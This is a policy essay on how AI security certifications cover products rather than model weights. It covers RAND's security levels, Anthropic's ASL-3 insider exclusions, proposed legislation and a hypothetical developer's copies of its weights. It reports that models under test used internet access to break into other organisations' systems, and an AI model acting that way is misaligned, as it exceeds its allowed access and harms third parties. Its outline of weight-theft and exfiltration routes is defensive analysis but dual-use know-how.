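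Agencies that need more protection can get OpenAI's models through Amazon or Microsoft. OpenAI lists FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5 for the API and Codex in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. Impact Levels are the Defense Department's scale for cloud services. Level 5 is for the more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Gov, which an agency hosts itself on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's government cloud has its own FedRAMP High and Defense Department authorizations, which cover that service.

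### Anthropic in other companies' boundaries

Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, and provides the documents on its trust portal. The most informative public statement of scope is the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which covers Claude for Enterprise and the Claude API until April 2029. It describes both as inside Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", meaning the computers that run the live service.

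Anthropic's highest federal authorization comes through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the government version of Claude runs inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary, so the FedRAMP Marketplace lists the authorization under Palantir's name. Claude Enterprise and the API that Anthropic runs itself have no FedRAMP authorization, although Anthropic is seeking one at the Moderate level for Claude Enterprise.

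Claude is also available through Google's Vertex AI at FedRAMP High, and through Amazon's GovCloud at FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5. Amazon offers it in separate regions for secret and top secret work as well. Amazon has to get each model authorized individually in GovCloud, so customers need to check the model's version as well as its name.

For contractors that handle CUI, Anthropic has an outside firm's attestation that Claude Enterprise meets SP 800-171 Revision 3. CMMC uses Revision 2, and customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read the attestation. In July, Anthropic told customers that Claude Enterprise "meets compliance requirements" for CUI. By November, it was saying more cautiously that the attestation is neither a government authorization nor a CMMC certification, and that customers must judge for themselves whether it is enough. The November wording is better because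 a defence contractor's cloud service needs FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent to hold CUI.

Even when a hosting environment is authorized, a customer may be restricted from using the model in it. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. By Anthropic's account, the designation now applies to Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts and subcontracts. A federal court in California ruled one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld a separate one in September. So Amazon's Impact Level 5 environment can be available for Claude while the department restricts contractors from using Claude there.

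### The developers side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | API and business versions of ChatGPT | Production environment for Claude for Enterprise and the API |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and some related products | Commercial products |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business "products and models" | Certificate held; the public registry entry gives no scope |
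| FedRAMP, own service | Moderate, for special versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | None |
| FedRAMP, another company's service | High, with Amazon and Microsoft | High, with Palantir, Amazon and Google |
| Defense Department cloud levels | At least Level 5, with Amazon and Microsoft | Levels 5 and 6, with Amazon |
| Training clusters, stored checkpoints, research code or test systems named? | No | No |

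Google, which makes the Gemini models, is also a large cloud company, so its certificates are mostly for Google Cloud and its office software, Google Workspace. Google publishes lists of the services and data centres they cover. These lists are much longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but they too consist of things that customers can buy. Customers can learn from them whether an assessor examined the service that runs Gemini, but they can learn much less about the systems Google's researchers used to build the models.

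FedScoop reported that Amazon had obtained FedRAMP High and Defense Department authorizations that allowed government customers to use both Claude and Meta's Llama. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama's weights. Since a service can qualify while running a model whose weights are public, its authorization isn't evidence that the weights of its other models are secret.

Anthropic makes much the same point about its own products. It correctly explains that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services". A customer can therefore look to the company that runs the model for a certificate, but the model has none of its own.

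### Where the weights are

A computer must load a model's weights to run it, so every certified product that runs a model contains a copy of them. The Texas certificate is therefore some evidence about the security of the weights. If an accountant tested the controls on who could log in to Anthropic's production servers, the test covered controls that also make it harder to copy the model from those servers.

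The weights exist in other places too. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't erase the work. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Researchers also need copies to adjust and test.

| Place | Why there is a copy | Public evidence of an outside assessment |
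|---|---|---|
| Developer's product servers | They answer customers' questions | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, for the products |
| Other companies' clouds | Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Palantir offers the model to its own customers | The cloud company's authorization |
| Classified government clouds | Agencies use the model for secret work | A government authorization, with few public details |
| Training clusters | The developer creates the weights there | None named |
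| Checkpoint storage | The developer saves its progress | None named |
| Research and test systems | Staff modify the model and look for dangerous abilities | None named |

An intruder needs only one of these copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of theft is 1% at each of the three places with an outside assessment and 3% at each of the other three. If the chances are independent, the yearly chance of theft from at least one place is 1 − (0.99³ × 0.97³), or about 11%. Making the three assessed places perfectly secure would reduce it only to about 9%.

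The number of places that hold model weights may grow. According to MeriTalk, the Defense Department's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study in October of how commercial AI and cloud companies could work on classified networks, including whether they could get one authorization that several military departments would accept. A shared authorization would spare the companies repeated approvals, so they would probably install their models in more government networks, and each installation that holds the weights would add a copy to protect.

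### Customers' data and the developer's secrets

The certificates cover products because customers asked for them, and customers worry mainly about their own data. An agency that uploads benefit claims to a chatbot is right to worry about that data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* presents the company's certificates as a way to help customers comply with privacy laws. When FedRAMP chose which AI services to assess first, it looked for features for large organisations and for the separation and protection of customers' data, and it put ChatGPT Enterprise at the top of its list.

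A foreign government may care more about the weights. If it steals them, it gets the trained model without paying for the training, and the theft might not affect any customers.

FedRAMP's minimum-scope rule, which is based on federal customer data, gives a provider some reason to include a system, such as a training cluster, if an intruder could use it to change the model in use, but hardly any reason if an intruder could only copy the model. Copying the weights without changing anything does not leak or alter any agency's data or make it unavailable. Altering the weights so that the model gives an agency false answers may well affect that agency's data.

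SOC 2 has a similar result for a different reason, because the accountant measures the controls against the company's commitments to customers. OpenAI's *Security measures*, for example, commits the company to keeping customers' data logically separate and its test systems separate from its live ones. Developers have less reason to promise customers that nobody will steal the model. A SOC 2 report can therefore cover confidentiality, as OpenAI's does, without covering the confidentiality of the model, the company's most valuable secret.

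ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing the risks of AI systems, comes closest to including the models. OpenAI's certificate covers its "products and models in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". A producer is an organisation that develops AI systems, so the scope appears to include at least some of the work of building models. But the auditor checks whether the company has working processes for assessing and managing AI's risks and effects on people. Security is only part of that, and the certificate isn't evidence that anyone tested the defences by trying to copy the weights from a storage server.

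Outsiders can learn even less about the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic obtained from Schellman. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the company and describes the standard in general terms, but does not give the certificate's scope.

### Anthropic's standard for protecting weights

The developers have written their own security standards for the risks that the certificates leave out. Anthropic's is the most explicit about which attackers it is meant to stop. It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards include a security standard intended to prevent theft of model weights.

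In October 2024, Anthropic described the measures it planned for ASL-3, and the description is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the model weights. Employees who needed access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason, using a physical authentication device and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait and to hire testers to simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers' software. These descriptions were not binding, but they address who can reach the weights, which the scope descriptions of the product certificates don't do.

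The standard did not promise protection from everyone. The October 2024 version was meant to stop ordinary criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new combinations of attack techniques or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, able to build new attacks from flaws that nobody else knows about
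- "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes ASL-3 as protection against weight theft by non-state attackers. That is a fair summary, although the standard also covered less targeted state campaigns.

Anthropic widened the last exclusion on 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all "state-compromised insiders", whereas an insider previously had to be both to be excluded. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

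Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered its standard just before having to meet it. He said the new wording excluded any employee with access to systems that process the weights. If so, the exclusion depends on an employee's access rather than their sophistication, and it applies to the people best placed to steal the model.

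The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. ASL-3 was meant mainly for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards in general) is more likely to cause than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The policy also had a threshold for models that could automate AI research, where the company's main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

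The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but much weaker if the thief publishes them. A single employee could then give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic could not withdraw that copy, whereas it can at least try to block a jailbreak on its own service. Theft is less likely because few employees are capable of it, but one theft could do as much harm as any jailbreak.

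### The 2026 version

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it has stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid.

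Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry diverge where state attackers become important. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For these, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels on the think tank's scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused to build better defences could fall behind less careful competitors.

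The industry recommendation for models that could automate AI research covers the insiders whom ASL-3 left out. Under it, a developer should be able to show that even employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to check the logs for insider threats and other problems, and carry out ambitious security research projects. By April it had launched the research projects.

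Outsiders check this policy less directly than an assessor checks a certified product. About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report, which describes its security measures among other things. The policy requires an outside review of that report only in certain circumstances, such as when a report on highly capable models has significant redactions. These reviewers must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities, and the policy does not require them to inspect the servers.

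A customer who wants assurance about the weights therefore has two incomplete kinds of evidence. An independent accountant writes the SOC 2 report, but it covers a service to customers. The ASL-3 standard covers the weights, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the standard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable arrangement. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international questionnaire for AI developers, OpenAI explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before the company can deploy it, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before the company can develop it further. The second rule matters for weights because a thief can steal an unreleased model. OpenAI adds that the general part of its risk management is "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST". A company can align its methods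 with a standard without an assessor confirming it, so this statement doesn't widen the scope of OpenAI's certificates.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends the second level for several dangerous abilities and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are more specific than "aligned with ISO 27001" because RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should stop. But a recommended level is still a target, and it doesn't show that an assessor found the company had met it.

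### What intruders and insiders reached

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology. According to the New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker took details about the design of the company's AI systems but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

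An employee forum is not a product, and OpenAI's published scope descriptions don't mention anything like it. The executives' reasoning has the same limit as the certificates. If a company treats an intrusion as a public matter only when customers' data is involved, outsiders will rarely hear about thefts of research. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

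The breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 was much closer to a certified product. OpenAI used Mixpanel's software to analyse how people used the website for its API. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported data about OpenAI's API customers, including names, email addresses, approximate locations, and browser details. OpenAI said the attacker had not entered its systems or taken any passwords, API keys, payment details, or conversations with its models. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals might use the data to write convincing fake emails.

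OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the API and privacy, and the breach happened during the period it covers. The accountant examined Mixpanel's controls only if OpenAI included the supplier in the report instead of carving it out. Customers can look this up in the report, but the public cannot. Customers should also check whether OpenAI describes the breach there, since the SOC 2 criteria require companies to disclose certain incidents. The stolen data was of little use for reaching the model weights, but a list of people who manage API accounts would help an intruder attack OpenAI's customers.

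In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he copied text into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

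The boundary around Google's cloud products did not stop him, because he already worked inside the company and the documents weren't customers' data. He stole documents rather than model weights, and weights are harder to move unnoticed because they are far larger. Anthropic used this fact when it introduced ASL-3. It announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model and staff would have a better chance of noticing. Such a limit protects weights much better than it protects a two-thousand-page design.

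Developers also rely on isolation when they test what their models can do. In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had believed isolated had working internet access, and that models being tested had used it to get into other organisations' systems. A developer's claim that its training or test systems are isolated therefore needs support from a recent test in which someone tried to get data out.

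## What would a certificate have to cover to speak for model weights?

An assessor certifying the security of model weights would have to find every copy, and then every system that could let someone take one. A product certificate starts with a service the developer sells, so it covers only the copies that run that service.

### One model in nine places

Suppose Fernhill, an invented AI developer, has 2,000 employees and one leading model. The model's weights take up two terabytes, and there are copies in nine places.

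| Place | Why there is a copy | Who runs the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Fernhill created the weights there | Fernhill |
| Checkpoint store | It holds snapshots from training | Fernhill |
| Evaluation cluster | Staff test the model for dangerous abilities | Fernhill |
| Fine-tuning cluster | Staff adjust the model for particular tasks | Fernhill |
| Interpretability cluster | Researchers study what happens inside the model | Fernhill |
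| Internal serving | Employees use the model in their own work | Fernhill |
| Two commercial clouds | Customers use the model | Two cloud companies |
| Government cloud | Agencies use the model | A cloud company |

The certificate for Fernhill's government version covers only one of the nine places that hold the model's weights. The assessor found separate accounts, vetted staff and strong encryption there, but a copy stolen from any of the other eight would be just as useful to a thief.

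If Fernhill adds a SOC 2 report on the service it sells through the two commercial clouds, outsiders will have examined the three places that hold customers' data. In the other six, Fernhill's staff create, test and alter the model, and they probably need wider access to the weights than anyone needs on a server that only answers questions.

Five more systems hold no weights but could let someone reach them:

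- **Identity system.** Fernhill's staff log in through it everywhere except the government cloud, which has its own accounts.
- **Code and build systems.** They produce the programs that load the weights. All nine places run these programs, so an intruder who altered one could make it copy the weights.
- **Job scheduler.** It assigns work to the chips in the training, evaluation, fine-tuning and interpretability clusters. Anyone who can submit a job can run a program next to the weights.
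- **Key management system.** It holds the keys that decrypt the stored weights in every place except the government cloud.
- **Administrators' laptops.** Administrators use them to change the settings of the other four systems.

There are now fourteen items to examine, and the government certificate covers one. Even that one depends on the build system, which the assessor may not have examined. An assessor with time for only one more item should probably choose the identity system over another cluster, because an intruder who controlled the identity system could try to log in to eight of the nine places.

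### RAND's five levels

The idea of starting from the weights owes much to the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) explained that it concentrated on weights rather than a developer's other secrets partly because they are valuable to a thief. They are also easier to defend, because most people who use them don't need to read them directly. A model's design is much smaller, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorise it.

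RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others don't involve the company's network, such as bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants or breaking into the building. So a certificate for weights has to cover people and premises as well as computers.

One item on the list is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which is the problem at Fernhill. RAND points out that one poorly protected copy is enough for a thief to take the weights, however good the rest of the security is. It also warns that extra spending on defenses against one group of attacks doesn't make up for neglecting another.

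RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers each one should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at the fourth level must also have the measures from the first three.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures for the weights | Existing standard that RAND includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them | None |
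| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keeping weights only on servers, and monitoring copies across the network | A NIST framework for developing software securely |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, and software that lets staff use weights without copying them | SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave | FedRAMP High |
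| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Protection equivalent to that for top secret information |

As the last column shows, FedRAMP High is one of dozens of requirements at SL4. A developer whose government product is authorized at FedRAMP High has met that requirement for one service, and may not have reached even SL2 in the cluster where it tests new models.

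RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought was unnecessary or impractical.

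RAND described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer can't yet get an SL3 certificate the way it can get an ISO one. That may change, as NIST (2026) listed a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop about data centre security. For now, outsiders mostly have to guess which level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2025, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that this was a personal estimate and that the developers had not published their levels.

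### A draft for the highest level

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In March 2026, the task force published the first draft of its standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

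The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the weights. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, has to take place in an enclave.

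Only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed can run in a weight enclave, so researchers can't write and run code there as they go. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network. Each enclave must be in a single building. A physical limit on its outgoing connection makes copying a model out slow, so staff have to carry encrypted storage devices for larger transfers.

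Fernhill could move six of its nine copies into such enclaves, but not the three that serve customers. The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that by then the models will be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. They may be right, but a developer that depends on selling access to its best model needs another way to secure the copies that serve customers.

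The draft also leaves open who would check all this. It adapts the rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets, but replaces the government official who accredits such a room with the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. A self-accredited facility could be very secure, but a customer would again have to rely on the developer's word. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether government involvement is necessary for vetting staff, and the same question applies to accreditation.

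### What current rules cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to starting from the weights. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its security commitments cover the most capable models throughout their life, including during training. Developers commit to keeping an internal register of every device and location that stores weights they have not made public. They also commit to stating which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders.

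For Fernhill, an accurate register would list all nine places, which in principle would solve the problem of the forgotten copy. But the code does not create a certificate, and the register is internal. A customer can learn that Fernhill signed the code, but not how many copies of the weights the company has.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. As signed, the act did not require an outside auditor to check those measures.

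The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 could lead to something closer to a certificate. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The preceding section covers the AI systems the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

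Section 1513 defines what needs protection far more broadly than CMMC, which protects controlled information. It covers AI systems that the department acquires and "all associated components" of their development and deployment. The law lists source code, model weights, training data, the methods used to build the system, and the software used to evaluate it. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

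It is less clear how many of Fernhill's nine copies the law would reach. If the department buys Fernhill's model, the definition seems to cover the copy in the evaluation cluster, because its weights are the same. But the requirements apply only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI under an agreement with the department, and Fernhill may have no such agreement if the department buys the model from a cloud company. The law also covers only systems that the department acquires, so it might not yet cover Fernhill's next model, which is still in training and may be the one a foreign government wants most.

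Congress also told the department to tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's tasks, and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. The department could reasonably use these instructions to set lighter rules for research clusters, but it could also use them to leave the clusters out of the requirements.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The law's only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department owed Congress a progress update, which it need not publish. Crowell & Moring also write that the department must build the framework as an extension of existing programmes such as CMMC, but the law requires this only "to the maximum extent feasible". That qualification could matter now that the department has suspended CMMC's compulsory outside assessments. A framework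 that extended CMMC in its current form could leave Fernhill to assess itself.

Two senators have proposed a reporting rule in the meantime. Their bill would combine compulsory reports with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). According to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), it would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts with the Defense Department and that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. These companies would have to report how they prevent the theft of weights, update the report every 90 days, and disclose thefts and other serious security incidents. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk.

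The bill would not set a minimum standard, so a contractor could report weak security and still comply. But it would have to report incidents affecting the security of its models, whether or not government data was involved. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report something like its 2023 forum intrusion, depending on whether the theft of design details counted as affecting a model's security.

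The bill is still with the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Such measures usually pass as part of a defence authorization act, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the 2027 act's future as uncertain.

There is also no finished technical standard for an assessor to use. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. NIST has since published a draft analysis, SP 800-239, which covers infrastructure for both training and running models, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That scope is wider than a product, but the draft offers recommendations, not a test that a developer could pass or fail.

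### Three places to draw the line

A certificate for weights could cover the whole company, everything that can reach the weights, or a small hardened enclave that contains them all.

**The whole company.** Fernhill's certificate would cover all 2,000 employees and their computers, including those in payroll and marketing. It would also cover the identity system and the forgotten test server. But the assessor would have limited time for thousands of machines, and would probably examine a small sample of each kind. The scope could still leave out three of the nine copies, because they are on equipment that belongs to the cloud companies.

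**The scope could cover everything that can reach the weights.** It would contain the nine places and the five systems, wherever they are and whoever owns them. PCI DSS has a similar rule for systems connected to card data. This design best matches how a thief would work, but its boundary is hard to find. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, notes that leading AI developers can have up to billions of lines of code. If every one of Fernhill's 900 engineers can change a program that runs in the training cluster, all 900 laptops can affect the weights.

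Fernhill can reduce that number by limiting who can make or approve changes to those programs. If only 30 engineers can, the assessor can examine 30 laptops instead of 900. The scope therefore shrinks as the company's security improves, so Fernhill would have a financial reason to improve it.

With a small enclave, Fernhill would move the weights into a few heavily protected rooms and let almost nothing else in. The assessor could examine every machine there closely. The SL5 draft takes this approach, which would leave a thief the fewest routes to the weights. But it requires new buildings, different chips and a different way of doing research, and the public service could not run inside the enclave.

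| Design | Copies covered | Systems that grant access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Six, unless Fernhill adds the clouds | All five | The assessor looks at each system only briefly |
| Everything that can reach the weights | Nine | All five | The boundary is hard to find and keeps moving |
| Small enclave | Six, after Fernhill moves them | Those that Fernhill rebuilds inside | Customers can't use a model that has no outside connection |

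The best choice for most developers is probably to have the certificate cover everything that can reach the weights, and to use enclaves to make that scope small enough to examine. A certificate that covers only an enclave has the same weakness as Fernhill's government certificate if there are copies of the weights outside the enclave. Fernhill could truthfully describe its enclave as certified to the highest standard while a researcher kept a second copy in the evaluation cluster.

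### Objections from the developers' side

A wide scope is expensive, and the assessor's fee may be the smallest part of the cost. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that monitoring tools from office networks may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI cluster. It adds that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to respond to an intrusion. If Fernhill's training cluster costs $3 million a day, stopping it for two days to investigate a false alarm wastes $6 million.

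Fernhill can often investigate without stopping the cluster. A thief has to get the weights out, so staff can close outside connections and let training continue. This doesn't help if the intruder wants to sabotage the model, and staff would then have to decide whether to trust the training run. But a developer whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce can justify paying for some false alarms.

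A second difficulty is that an AI developer's systems and access change every week. Fernhill saves new checkpoints, rents another cluster or gives a new team access to the model, so a list of nine places would soon be out of date. Under CMMC's rules, some changes like these would require a new assessment, and a developer could not go through one every few days.

The assessor could instead certify the process that keeps the list accurate. Fernhill would register each new copy before creating it, and the assessor would make unannounced visits to check the register. On each visit, the assessor could search the company's storage for very large files and check the logs for programs that had read them. One unregistered copy would be a serious failure. The search would find most copies made carelessly, but it would miss a copy that someone had split up and disguised.

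Researchers also complain, with some justification, that tight controls slow them down. An interpretability researcher typically runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries something else. If each attempt had to go through testing and signing, a morning's work might take weeks, and less careful competitors could get ahead.

Researchers could do exploratory work on an older or smaller model and move to the leading model only with code that already works. They could also use the kind of restricted software that RAND recommends, which lets them ask questions about the weights without being able to copy them. Neither approach covers every case, because some questions arise only in the most capable models, and the restricted software may not support a new kind of experiment. A developer might reasonably accept weaker controls on one research cluster for a time, as long as its certificate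 stated this.

The hardest objection concerns the public service. A model that answers millions of people has to be connected to them, so it can't run on an isolated network. Limiting how fast data can leave is also much less effective there. If Fernhill capped an internal cluster at one megabyte a second, copying the two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. But the public service might send out a million tokens (pieces of words) a second, or about four megabytes. In under six days, its ordinary answers would add up to as much data as the weights.

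Fernhill could divide the service into 100 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit of 40 kilobytes a second. An intruder who controlled one group would need about 19 months to copy the weights. An intruder who controlled all 100 could take a different part from each and finish in under six days, but this would displace every genuine answer, and customers would notice. So the limit can work if the groups are separate enough that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

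Confidential computing would also help. It keeps the weights encrypted except while the chip is using them, so even someone who controls the surrounding computer can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a sensible next step, although it was not ready for production use in 2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the leading commercial chips still fell short of their needs in March 2026, partly because manufacturers did not design the protection to resist physical attacks. This matters most for the copies in other companies' clouds, where Fernhill has to trust those companies' buildings and staff.

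### What a scope statement should disclose

A public scope statement for weights should disclose how many copies the assessor examined, what the developer left out and why, how testers checked the separation, and which attackers the security is meant to stop. A useful statement for Fernhill might contain these points:

- **Copies.** On 1 November, Fernhill held the weights of its leading model in nine places. The assessor examined eight of them, including the three in other companies' clouds.
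- **Exclusions.** The assessor did not examine the interpretability cluster, where 25 researchers can run code that nobody has reviewed.
- **Connected systems.** The assessor examined the identity, build, scheduling and key management systems, and 12 of the 40 administrators' laptops.
- **Tested separation.** Hired testers started with an ordinary employee's laptop and spent four weeks trying to copy the weights. They managed to submit a job to the evaluation cluster, but could not get any data out. Fernhill then closed that route, and the testers confirmed that it was closed.
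- **Attackers.** Fernhill's security should stop criminal groups and individual employees. It may not stop a foreign government that targets the company.
- **Changes.** Fernhill must tell the assessor about any new location within 30 days, and the statement expires after a year.

This is much more useful than a badge on a website, though less impressive. A government agency could see that the interpretability cluster is probably the weakest point and ask Fernhill when it will bring the cluster into scope. The agency could also see that it should not rely on Fernhill to keep a hostile state from getting the model.

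The number of copies is especially important because it lets a reader work out how much the assessor did not examine. If the assessor examined eight of twenty locations, the reader needs both numbers to see that twelve were left out. Fernhill should also state whether its count includes checkpoints and slightly adjusted versions of the model.

It is just as important for a certificate to state which attackers it covers. Testers who spend four weeks on an office laptop can show that a typical criminal would struggle, but not what would happen if an intelligence service recruited an administrator. Two developers' claims that their weights are "protected against theft" are not comparable if one means theft by criminals and the other means theft by states. RAND's levels would give them a common way to state which they mean, as long as an outside assessor checked the claim.

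Fernhill might object that such a statement would help intruders, and it would help them a little, since it points to the interpretability cluster. The company could fix the weakness before publishing, or give the details of exclusions only to customers and government bodies under a confidentiality agreement. It should still publish the number of copies the assessor left out, because an intruder can't do much with the number alone.
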